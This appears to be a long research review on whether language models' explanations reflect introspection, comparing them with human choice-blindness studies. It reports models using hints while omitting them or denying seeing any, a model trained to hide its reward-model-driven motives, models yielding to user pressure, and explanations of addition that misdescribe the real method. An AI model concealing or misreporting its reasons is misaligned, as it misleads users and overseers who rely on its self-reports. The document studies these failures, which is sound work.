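There is also evidence that explanations contain more than common knowledge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other models predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations that contained only what any model would expect should have helped much less. For example, a model facing a moral dilemma may say that it avoids taking active measures, which helps because it identifies which of several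 reasonable principles fits the model's behavior. But the model might have inferred the principle from its own answer, so the result is better evidence against the idea that models all give the same typical explanation than it is for introspection.

### What would show access

To rule out a common source, an experimenter has to separate the true cause of a choice from everything an outsider could use to guess it. An explanation shows access only if it changes with the true cause while the situation and the choice stay the same:

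$$P\big(e \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(c = c_1)\big) \neq P\big(e \mid x, y, \mathrm{do}(c = c_2)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the situation, $y$ the choice and $c$ the cause inside the model. The term "do" means the experimenter sets the cause instead of waiting for it to vary. The explanation must also correctly name which cause, $c_1$ or $c_2$, was at work.

This is hard to arrange, because a model's activations $h$ follow from its text and its weights:

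$$h = f(x, y; \Theta)$$

If the text and the weights stay the same, so does the cause of the model's answer. Asking again may produce a different explanation, since models choose their words partly at random, but the difference can't reflect a different cause. Adding a hint to the prompt can change the cause, but it also changes the situation, and an outsider who reads the prompt can see the hint.

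- The experimenter can change the weights. She might train one copy of a model to care about size and another to care about quiet, then offer both an apartment that is larger and quieter than the alternative. Both should take it, and their explanations should differ.
- She can alter the activations directly and leave the text alone.
- She can compare models, by giving the same transcript to a second model with different weights and asking it to explain the first one's choice. This is the observer test again. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model can take over another's conversation history and continue as if it had been there all along.

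*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes a weakness in the first two options. The intervention may change the report without going through the state that the report describes. Training a model to choose large apartments might also make it more likely to write "I care about size," just as a person might pick up a habit and a slogan from the same advertisement. The post proposes finding an intervention that changes an internal state but can't plausibly lead to an accurate report except through that state.

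In Lindsey's example, an experimenter stimulates the activations that make a model likely to write "love," then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" because the stimulation has made that word the most likely one. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be both accurate and dependent on the state it describes, through a process inside the model rather than through words the model has already written. The model must also register the state before putting it into words.

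In his main experiment, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Answering yes requires more than repeating the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it. Until then, the visible text was the same with and without the injection, so an outsider could not have detected the injection by reading it.

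This is some of the best evidence that models have any access to their own states, but the models usually failed, and they don't normally have thoughts injected into them. Lindsey also warns that the details models added, such as calling the pattern "overly intense," may be confabulated. According to a later edit to the post on causal bypassing, even the yes-or-no question may not fully avoid the problem. Noticing a stray concept is also different from knowing why one picked an apartment.

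Two further checks would make the test stronger. First, Tang and colleagues require reports to be accurate for natural states as well as altered ones, because a model that succeeds only on altered states may just be detecting that something is abnormal. Second, an explanation should stay the same when the cause does. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) describes three models that failed a version of this check. Their reports moved from one mechanism to another when the intervention stayed the same and only the examples in the prompt changed.

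### How private introspection has to be

Comșa and Shanahan use a less demanding criterion. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The six-step account of the elephant poem fails this test because nothing suggests that the steps came from whatever produced the poem. Comșa and Shanahan do accept a case where a model judged from its own sentence how random its word choices were. Song, Lederman and colleagues dispute that this case is introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025).

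Song and colleagues object that the criterion counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also finds lightweight accounts of this kind too permissive. She argues that models' self-reports rest on public text, which would equally support a judgment about another system.

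The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan's definition fits theories on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those theories are right about people, but they count some of the inferences models make about themselves as introspection. Their criterion still excludes a report that comes only from a shared theory, because that report would be the same whatever had caused the choice. But meeting this criterion can't show that a model knows anything about itself that a careful reader of the transcript doesn't, and the stricter definition is better for that purpose.

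### Explanations in another language or persona

If explanations come from a culture's theories, as Nisbett and Wilson's remarks on subcultures imply, a model's explanations might change with the language or persona it uses, even when its choices don't. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this for language in *Lost in Interpretation*. They gave two small models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, check facts or detect hate speech. The models had to answer, copy the words that supported the answer and explain it, either in the language of the text or in English.

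The language of the explanation changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it affected which words the models cited. The researchers hid the cited words and checked whether the answer changed. When one model judged Hindi sentences, its answer changed 72% of the time if it had explained itself in Hindi and 46% if it had used English. The rate was lower for English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

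In one example, the model had to decide whether "She used an umbrella because of the rain" follows from a sentence saying that it was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house. When it explained itself in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding those words changed its answer. In English it cited only the rain, and hiding that word did not change its answer.

For logic and fact checking, English explanations cited words closer to those that human annotators had marked in 12 of 16 combinations. The annotators had worked on the English originals, so this would be expected if the models were giving an English speaker's typical explanation. For hate speech, the figure was only 4 of 8. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee identical answers, since a model could be right about different sentences in each condition. English doesn't always make models less faithful, either.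 *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) checked whether models' stated verdicts on the solvability of math problems matched what their activations indicated. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts matched best in English, while those of Gemma and Qwen models matched better in less common languages.

Personas seem to matter less. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, told three models to judge possible hate speech as, for example, a woman, a Muslim or a 15-year-old, and to list the words behind each judgment. Agreement on the words among personas of the same type ranged from .65 to .83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With Mistral-Medium, political personas agreed on the words at .75 but on the verdicts at only .57. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the shared-theory account would lead one to expect stable verdicts and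 shifting reasons instead. However, a few words of instruction may not be enough to give a model a subculture's theories. Because the verdicts also changed, the study can't show how personas affect explanations of the same choice.

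## Swapped choices: explaining what one did not choose

A person can give the right reason for a choice without knowing what caused it, if her reasons happen to be typical. An experimenter can largely rule out such luck by asking her to explain a choice she never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. After the rest, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

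### Reasons for the wrong photograph

Suppose a participant picks a photograph of a dark-haired woman, is handed one of a blonde woman instead, and says she chose her for her blonde hair. That can't have been her reason, because the woman she picked had dark hair. A vaguer reason is weaker evidence of confabulation. If she says that the woman has a kind face, she may be correctly reporting what drew her to the first photograph, since both women might have kind faces.

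If people normally observe their reasons, they might explain their real choices in more detail or more confidently than the swapped ones. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, the two kinds of explanation in the 2005 study did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues compared them more closely, using word frequencies and latent semantic analysis, which estimates how similar texts are in meaning based on which words tend to occur together. They found very few differences.

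This makes it more plausible that people produce both kinds of explanation in the same way, by looking at the face in front of them and naming something people generally find attractive, which an outsider could also do. But explanations from different sources can read alike. The comparison does show that nobody can reliably recognize an invented explanation by its wording.

Memory complicates the result, because a participant who has forgotten which face she chose can't report why she chose it, even if she clearly knew her reasons a moment earlier. In another study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom had people choose between abstract patterns as well as faces. In a later memory test, participants often remembered the picture that had been swapped in as the one they had chosen. Either their memory of the original choice was weak, or the swap replaced it.

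It also seems unlikely that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Petter Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterward had confirmed the effect was real. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) reports that 84% of participants said they would have noticed such a swap, which would be a strange answer from people who had just noticed one. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* describes the effect as persisting when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

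People may also not care much which of two strangers' faces they picked. In taste and smell tests of two consumer goods, described in Johansson's thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), people detected up to a third of the swaps. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) puts detection at 33% to 50% in research where experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People therefore seem to notice more when they have a prior opinion, but many still defended the opposite of what they had just said.

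Wu also describes studies in which the swap had lasting effects. Swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Bem's self-perception theory would predict this, because someone who believes she chose a face has evidence that she likes it.

### What the reasons refer to

Wu's own experiment used texts instead of faces, which makes it easier to check which option a reason refers to. He recruited 50 people online and showed each one 20 conversations with an AI assistant. For each conversation, they chose the better of two responses. Developers collect this kind of judgment to train reward models. After four of each participant's choices, 200 in all, the next page showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice in the page's heading, and asked for a justification.

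| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that matched the response they had selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that matched the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one conversation, the user asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose a response about the planet Venus. That response was then replaced with one that said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised the replacement for giving "specific and accurate information" about how bright Lucifer is.

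Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly followed the swapped text like this. More than a third matched the response the participant had originally chosen, though the participant hadn't reported a swap. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. Some of these participants may have typed the reason they already had in mind without reading the page, since a paragraph is easier to skip than a face. In either case, they weren't making up a reason to fit the swapped text.

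These proportions are uncertain, though. Language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, and they sorted only the justifications for swapped choices. Two responses to the same question often have a lot in common, so some justifications would match the original response by coincidence, and the study doesn't show how many.

The experiment also gives some support to the concerns about politeness and weak preferences. Eleven participants reported at least one swap when it happened. Another nine reported none but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Wu cites recent research in which changes in people's pupils suggested that they had registered some swaps they didn't report. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing preference labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so many of them may have had only weak preferences to remember.

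### Fifteen models and a false attribution

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama, Gemini and Qwen. Each model chose the better response and explained why. The user's next message took one of three forms:

- **False attribution.** The user calmly said that the model had preferred the other response, and asked it to elaborate.
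- **Open pressure.** The user named the model's choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- **Control.** The user named the choice correctly and asked the model to elaborate, in the same words as in the false attribution.

Nine of the models accepted the false attribution no more than 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions, but its response to the other one closely resembled human choice blindness. It had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive." When the user told the model it had preferred Response A, it praised the response as focused and clear.

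Under open pressure, the models gave in far more often, with a median rate of 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu left two others, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, out of the pressure results because a coding error had sent them a message that combined pressure with a false attribution. He had run these two first, and he corrected the error before running the rest.

Most of these models could catch the false attribution by rereading their first answers, which were still in the conversation. Noticing the swap this way isn't introspection, because another model with the same transcript would notice it too, as would a person holding a signed note of her choice. It is therefore not evidence that the models know their own choices better than people do.

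To find out how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with first answers that contained only the letter of the chosen response. Four models then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed the surge in blindness to "over 50%" that Wu's summary describes, going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false attribution almost every time, and one accepted it less often than before.

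Wu concludes that some models had been checking the user's claim against the text of their earlier reasons. This is plausible, but the chosen letter was visible in both versions. A model with no written argument to contradict may just be more likely to go along with the user. It may also treat the question as a request for the best case for the response the user says it chose.

Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more often when their original preference was weak. However, he classified a preference as strong if it agreed with the human annotators' choice, which measures how conventional the preference was rather than how strongly the model held it.

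### A choice that never existed

When a model has not written its choice down, it may not have made one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers ranged across all ten.

They can't have been recalling a choice, because the weights and the text up to "DONE" were the same in every run. If $x$ is that text, $q$ the later question, $h$ the activations, $a$ the answer and $\Theta$ the weights, then for any two runs

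$$h_1(x) = h_2(x), \qquad a_1, a_2 \sim P(a \mid x, q; \Theta)$$

If one run ends with option 3 and another with option 7, the model was in the same state both times when it generated the claim that it had chosen. The runs diverged only afterward, when the model drew its answer at random from the probabilities. A model could in principle select the same option every time, but then its later answers would have been the same.

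The models could keep to a secret choice if the prompt stated it. When told it was option 8, they later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also let the models pick at random and added each pick to the conversation. The models then kept that pick about 99% of the time and justified it in their explanations. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, they repeated that reason.

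A model's explanations of its random picks closely resemble the reasons people gave for choosing swapped photographs. If a model in the same state picks option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, no preference explains the difference, yet the model will produce a justification for either pick. Its explanation might still be correct about why both options were likely, since the model's weights determine that.

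The way these models work is enough to show that no choice existed. The experiment is useful because it shows that the models answer the question anyway. The argument applies only to choices that a model hasn't recorded anywhere, because a model that names an option in its chain of thought has made a choice.

### Words put in a model's mouth

A better counterpart to the photograph experiment would change the model's own answer, as Lindsey did with several versions of Claude. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in a random word, such as "bread," as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

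A careful reader could often give the same answer, because "bread" is an unlikely response to a sentence about something else. The model might likewise infer from the text what it would have said, or it might use its earlier activations, which already contained a prediction of its answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then became significantly less likely to call the word an accident.

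He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching pattern reduced denials more than the pattern for an unrelated word did. The matching pattern had no similar effect when he added it after "bread," while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say that word. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other versions of Claude.

The visible text was the same in each case, so the model's answer depended on an earlier internal state, as the formal test requires. But the added pattern might have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, and the model could then have arrived at "bread" by working out its likely answer from the sentence again. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out a major misreading but not a subtler change in what the sentence suggested. Lindsey describes a spectrum between recomputing an answer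 from the raw text and consulting a stored intention.

When the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, though the real cause was Lindsey's intervention. In one example, it then acknowledged that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. The model seems to have had some access to what it had been about to say but none to why, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process.

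### Injected thoughts and misleading prompts

Lindsey's other main experiment, in which models sometimes noticed an injected thought, has drawn a more direct objection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions:

- **Privileged access.** The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
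- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation that is about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess."

They consider privileged access insufficient for introspection because everything a model does depends on its internal states. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule could also print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, which might be accurate but wouldn't involve self-monitoring.

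Some earlier experiments did not show even privileged access. Researchers had sorted sentences into groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. When they redefined the groups so that they no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

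Injected thoughts do provide privileged access. But in Lindsey's trials, a model's activations were unusual exactly when he had altered them, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected some injections on ordinary trials and rarely reported one that wasn't there. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed.

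The question may have contributed to that mistake because it allowed only two answers, that someone had injected a thought or that nothing had happened. A model that had just read that it was obsessed with sushi had some reason to choose the first. So the researchers also offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers, also failed with three.

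Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude this way because people outside Anthropic don't have access to the model Lindsey used. They also don't claim that their test can settle whether a model introspects. A model could pass by recognizing the marks that each kind of interference leaves, and a model that does monitor its own states could fail because it might not know where they came from. Similarly, a person can know that she feels sick without knowing whether a virus or her lunch caused it. Not knowing the cause is still a serious limitation when a model explains its choices, because someone who asks "why did you choose that?" wants to know the cause.

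Their objection is weaker against the experiment with "bread." A general sense that something was wrong should have made the model more likely to disown the word, and the matching concept had more effect than an unrelated one. But the experiment doesn't establish second-order computation either. As Lindsey suggests, the model may simply have a mechanism that checks whether a word is consistent with its earlier prediction.

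Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide evidence that detecting an injection can involve more than a general reaction to disturbance. They injected concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

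The researchers also gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its prediction from one of its last layers. With the most favorable prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread." Overall, the predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. If the mechanism had detected only that something was unusual, the predictions would have carried none. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Singh and colleagues cite, argue that models can't reliably identify an injected concept and often guess common words. Picking from a list is easier than naming a concept unaided, which may explain part of the disagreement.

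Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim that the model has second-order awareness of its states. Injections also shifted its answers to some unrelated questions that it tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 25.8 percentage points. The model detected injections about as well when the prompt falsely said that researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't distinguish injection from retraining.

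## Planted cues and mental arithmetic: model explanations checked against known causes

In the stocking study, position affected the shoppers' choices overall, but nobody could tell which shoppers would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. With a language model, researchers can identify which individual answers change because of a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with the hint in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of its first answer. If they also make the model write its most probable token every time, instead of choosing partly at random, its answer should change only when the text does. They can then check whether the model's explanations for the changed answers mention the hint.

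### Hints that models use but don't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that followed several worked examples. In one version, the correct answer to every example was the first option, which made the models more likely to choose the first option on the new question. Like the shoppers' explanations, the models' chains of thought defended the choice with arguments about content and didn't mention position.

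In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models also used hints without saying so. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a clearer failure than leaving out a hint, because the reasoning models said something false. They wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while relying on one. This is closer to what the shoppers did when they told interviewers that position had no effect.

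Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. They used three kinds of hint:

- A sentence at the start of the prompt said which answer a Stanford professor thought was right.
- A tag in XML, a format that programs use to label data, contained the answer.
- Black squares marked the correct answers in the worked examples and the suggested answer in the new question.

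The researchers always hinted at an answer other than the model's original one and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the chains of thought left out the hint. When the hint was the tag or the squares, nearly all of them left it out.

These rates are approximate. Another language model classified whether each chain mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' judgments 80% of the time. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because any added text can change an answer, and when there are only a few options, a random change will often be to the suggested one.

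Models mentioned the professor more often than the black squares, as we would expect if they explain their answers with common beliefs about causes. People often say they believe something because an expert told them, but hardly anyone says they chose an answer because it had a black square next to it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest a different reason, that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging. A model could do this out of something like courtesy, without any theory about what caused its answer.

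### Incomplete and false explanations

Zaman and Srivastava don't think these omissions show that the chains of thought were unfaithful. Many things inside a model contribute to an answer, and a paragraph of text can't include them all. An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still describe reasoning that helped produce the answer.

To test this, they took the chains that had omitted the hint and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to it. This happened for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% with the smallest Llama model and the black squares. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

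But a chain of thought can affect an answer and still misrepresent how the model got there. Suppose a shopper prefers the rightmost pair of stockings because of its position, then talks herself into buying it by praising the fabric. If someone interrupted her, she might not buy it. Her praise contributed to the purchase, but she would be wrong to think that the fabric was what first attracted her.

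Zaman and Srivastava also reasoned that if the models were only abbreviating their explanations, they should sometimes mention the hint when they explained the same answer repeatedly. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

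Here $n$ is the number of responses to a question that switched to the suggested answer, $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and the average is over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma reached almost .9 with 16 explanations, while the two Llama models stayed below .5. With the tag and the squares, extra explanations made little difference.

The result for Gemma shows that it could mention the professor, but not that it usually did. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning him, a set of 16 would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, but a user who asked once would probably not hear about him. For the other two hints, which are more like the position of the stockings, the test gives little evidence that the models were merely being brief.

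In a further analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that hints influenced answers partly through chains of thought that never mentioned them. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to generate arguments for option B and then choose B because of them. The model's explanation would correctly cite those arguments but omit the opinion that prompted them. Similarly, the woman in Newell and Shanks's example orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy but has forgotten that her mother told her so.

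In at least one case, however, a model's explanation got the order of events wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user suggested the answer to a calculation. The model worked backward from the suggestion to find steps leading to it, but its chain of thought presented the steps as if they had come first. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps ended at the new one. The model didn't work backward when it had to find the square root of 64, which it could calculate, and it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

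The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and their method couldn't show why the model attended to the suggestion at all. Still, the chain of thought seems misleading rather than merely incomplete, because a reader would think the steps led to the answer when the answer determined the steps.

### Why a hint might go unmentioned

A model may leave out a hint because of a shared theory, but it may also take the task to be a request for justification, like Bortolotti's shopper Swati. A student who has to show her work on an exam doesn't write that she saw the answer on her neighbor's paper, partly because she would get into trouble, but also because seeing it there isn't a reason why the answer is correct. The worked solutions that models learn from likewise rarely mention how the writer came to suspect the answer. Taking the task as a request for justification could explain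 most of the omissions, but not why a model would write that it saw no hints.

Alternatively, training may have taught the model to conceal its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to do this. Those researchers trained it on text saying that reward models have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They also encouraged it to satisfy these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate."

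Lindsey and colleagues found activations representing these biases in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversation format. Suppressing the activations changed the soup answer to "vegetables." But the planted motive accounted for only part of the push toward chocolate. Most of it came from elsewhere, apparently from a simple tendency to bring up chocolate whenever the topic was recipes.

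This shows that training can teach a model to hide a motive when trainers penalize it for mentioning one. Ordinary training might have the same effect if raters dislike explanations that mention copying an answer, but this result doesn't establish that.

Adding observers to the hint tests described here would help to separate these possibilities. A researcher could show a second model the question, the hint and the first model's two answers, and ask why the first model switched. If the second model names the hint, it has explained the switch better than the first model did. That would suggest that the first model concealed the hint's influence or misread the request for an explanation as a request for a justification, since models can evidently recognize that the hint mattered. If the second model also leaves out the hint and cites the merits of the answer, the two models probably share a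 theory about why anyone chooses an answer.

Comparing the false reasons is harder here than in the job applicant study. A wrong answer may have only one or two possible arguments for it, so two models might give the same one by coincidence. The researcher would need questions whose wrong answers can be supported by several plausible arguments. She could also ask the first model more directly, "What caused you to switch, whether or not it was a good reason?" A model that had only been justifying its answer should then be more likely to mention the hint.

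### Supplying the missing fact

The hint tests start with a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, started with the explanation instead. Rastogi gave a model quiz questions with possible answers, mostly people and films, each with a short profile. For each question, the model chose an answer, then named one it had ruled out and said what was missing from that answer's profile. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked the original question again.

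In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had six films to choose from and had to say which of two had the director who died later. It picked *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying the director had died in 2010, which didn't need to be true, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It kept its original answer when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football, or added either sentence to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned.

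This design avoids a limitation of the applicant study, in which each participant read only one version of the file. Here the same model judged both versions, with no memory of the first. When Rastogi repeated the original prompts unchanged, the models made the same choice all 1,264 times, so changes in the text must have caused the switches.

Most cases were less clear than the one about the films. In about 380 cases with three models and four options, the missing fact but not the irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected option 25 times, and the reverse happened 7 times. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even after correcting for the 12 comparisons that Rastogi tested, but it is a net of only 18 choices, or less than 5%. With six options, the figures were 32 and 15, and with three other models they were 10 and 6. Neither of those differences was statistically significant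 after the correction.

The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence, which did not supply what the model said was missing. With six options, there were 36 cases where the model switched to the option containing the sentence when that was the rejected option, but not when it was another option. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The rejected option was usually the model's second choice, so almost any disturbance may have been enough to change the decision.

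The stated reasons were also often false. About 32% of the specific complaints were that the profile lacked a fact it actually contained. In a pilot, the models named something a rival lacked in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked directly, but their accuracy was almost the same.

Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. One complication is that the sentences supplying the missing fact differed in fluency from the irrelevant ones, and the main effect weakened when he compared sentences of similar fluency. Automatic scoring is another complication, since an early version of his program mistook the rejected option for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

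Even a much stronger effect wouldn't show that the models had observed their reasons. Anyone who reads a question about which director died later can guess that a profile without a date of death is at a disadvantage. To learn more, Rastogi would have to compare the models' stated reasons with the guesses of observers who saw the same profiles.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In these experiments, researchers know what changed an answer but not the steps that led to it. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it used two paths at the same time:

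- An approximate path treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and estimated that the sum was near 92.
- A more precise path registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and looked up the last digit of the sum, which is 5.

The two paths then combined to give the answer:

$$s \approx 92, \qquad s \equiv 6 + 9 \equiv 5 \pmod{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 95$$

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this simplified form, the method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

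The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each of its components responded to. Some components were active only when the numbers fell within a certain range, others only when the numbers had particular last digits. The model had in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, as people do, but schools don't teach the rest of its method.

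When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1," and added the tens to get 9. They traced the sum again as part of this conversation and found the same two paths. The reply was right that 6 and 9 determined the last digit, but the tracing showed no carrying, and the reply left out the estimate.

Nearly anyone would give the same reply without knowing anything about how Claude adds. The reply is true of people who add on paper, and people wrote most of the explanations in the training text. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its actual method to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, while a separate part of training shapes whatever internal process gets the sums right. This example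 illustrates the argument for a shared-theory account of models.

The addition case is better evidence for that account than the hint tests, because it is hard to see why training would teach a model to hide how it adds. The model may still have taken "how did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 is correct, which the schoolbook method does. People ask children this question for that purpose. But the reply was in the first person and past tense, so most users would take it as a description of what the model had done.

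Other models seem to add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add by manipulating those positions with the Clock algorithm. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look ahead by only one digit when they add, which works fairly well for two numbers but fails for sums of more numbers, where the carrying is more complicated. Looking ahead this way is a little like carrying, so although all these models could give the same schoolbook explanation, "I carried the 1", it may be closer to the truth for some of them than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

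Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model's explanation named a real cause of its answer. They described to the model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model answered "visual disturbances," then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Activations representing preeclampsia were present before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested checking for decreased appetite instead, which would fit gallbladder disease, a diagnosis also represented in its activations.

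A doctor who read the case would also have said preeclampsia, so the model could have produced its explanation from medical knowledge, without access to its earlier activations. If the model always gives the explanation a competent person would give, its explanation will be right for the patient, where it reasons roughly as a doctor does, and wrong for the sum.

### How far to trust the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues couldn't read these steps directly from the model, so they trained a more legible network to imitate part of it. This network has 30 million components, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced how the components affected one another on a particular prompt. The imitation isn't perfect, so the trace is a hypothesis about the original model. They tested this hypothesis by changing the original model's activations.

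For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace showed it arriving first at Texas and then at Austin. When the researchers suppressed the activations for Texas and added those for California, the model answered "Sacramento." A mistaken trace would probably not have predicted this result.

The researchers tested part of the addition method in a similar way. The component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model read citations of scientific articles. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 to that gives 1995. When they replaced the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the component determines the last digit of a sum.

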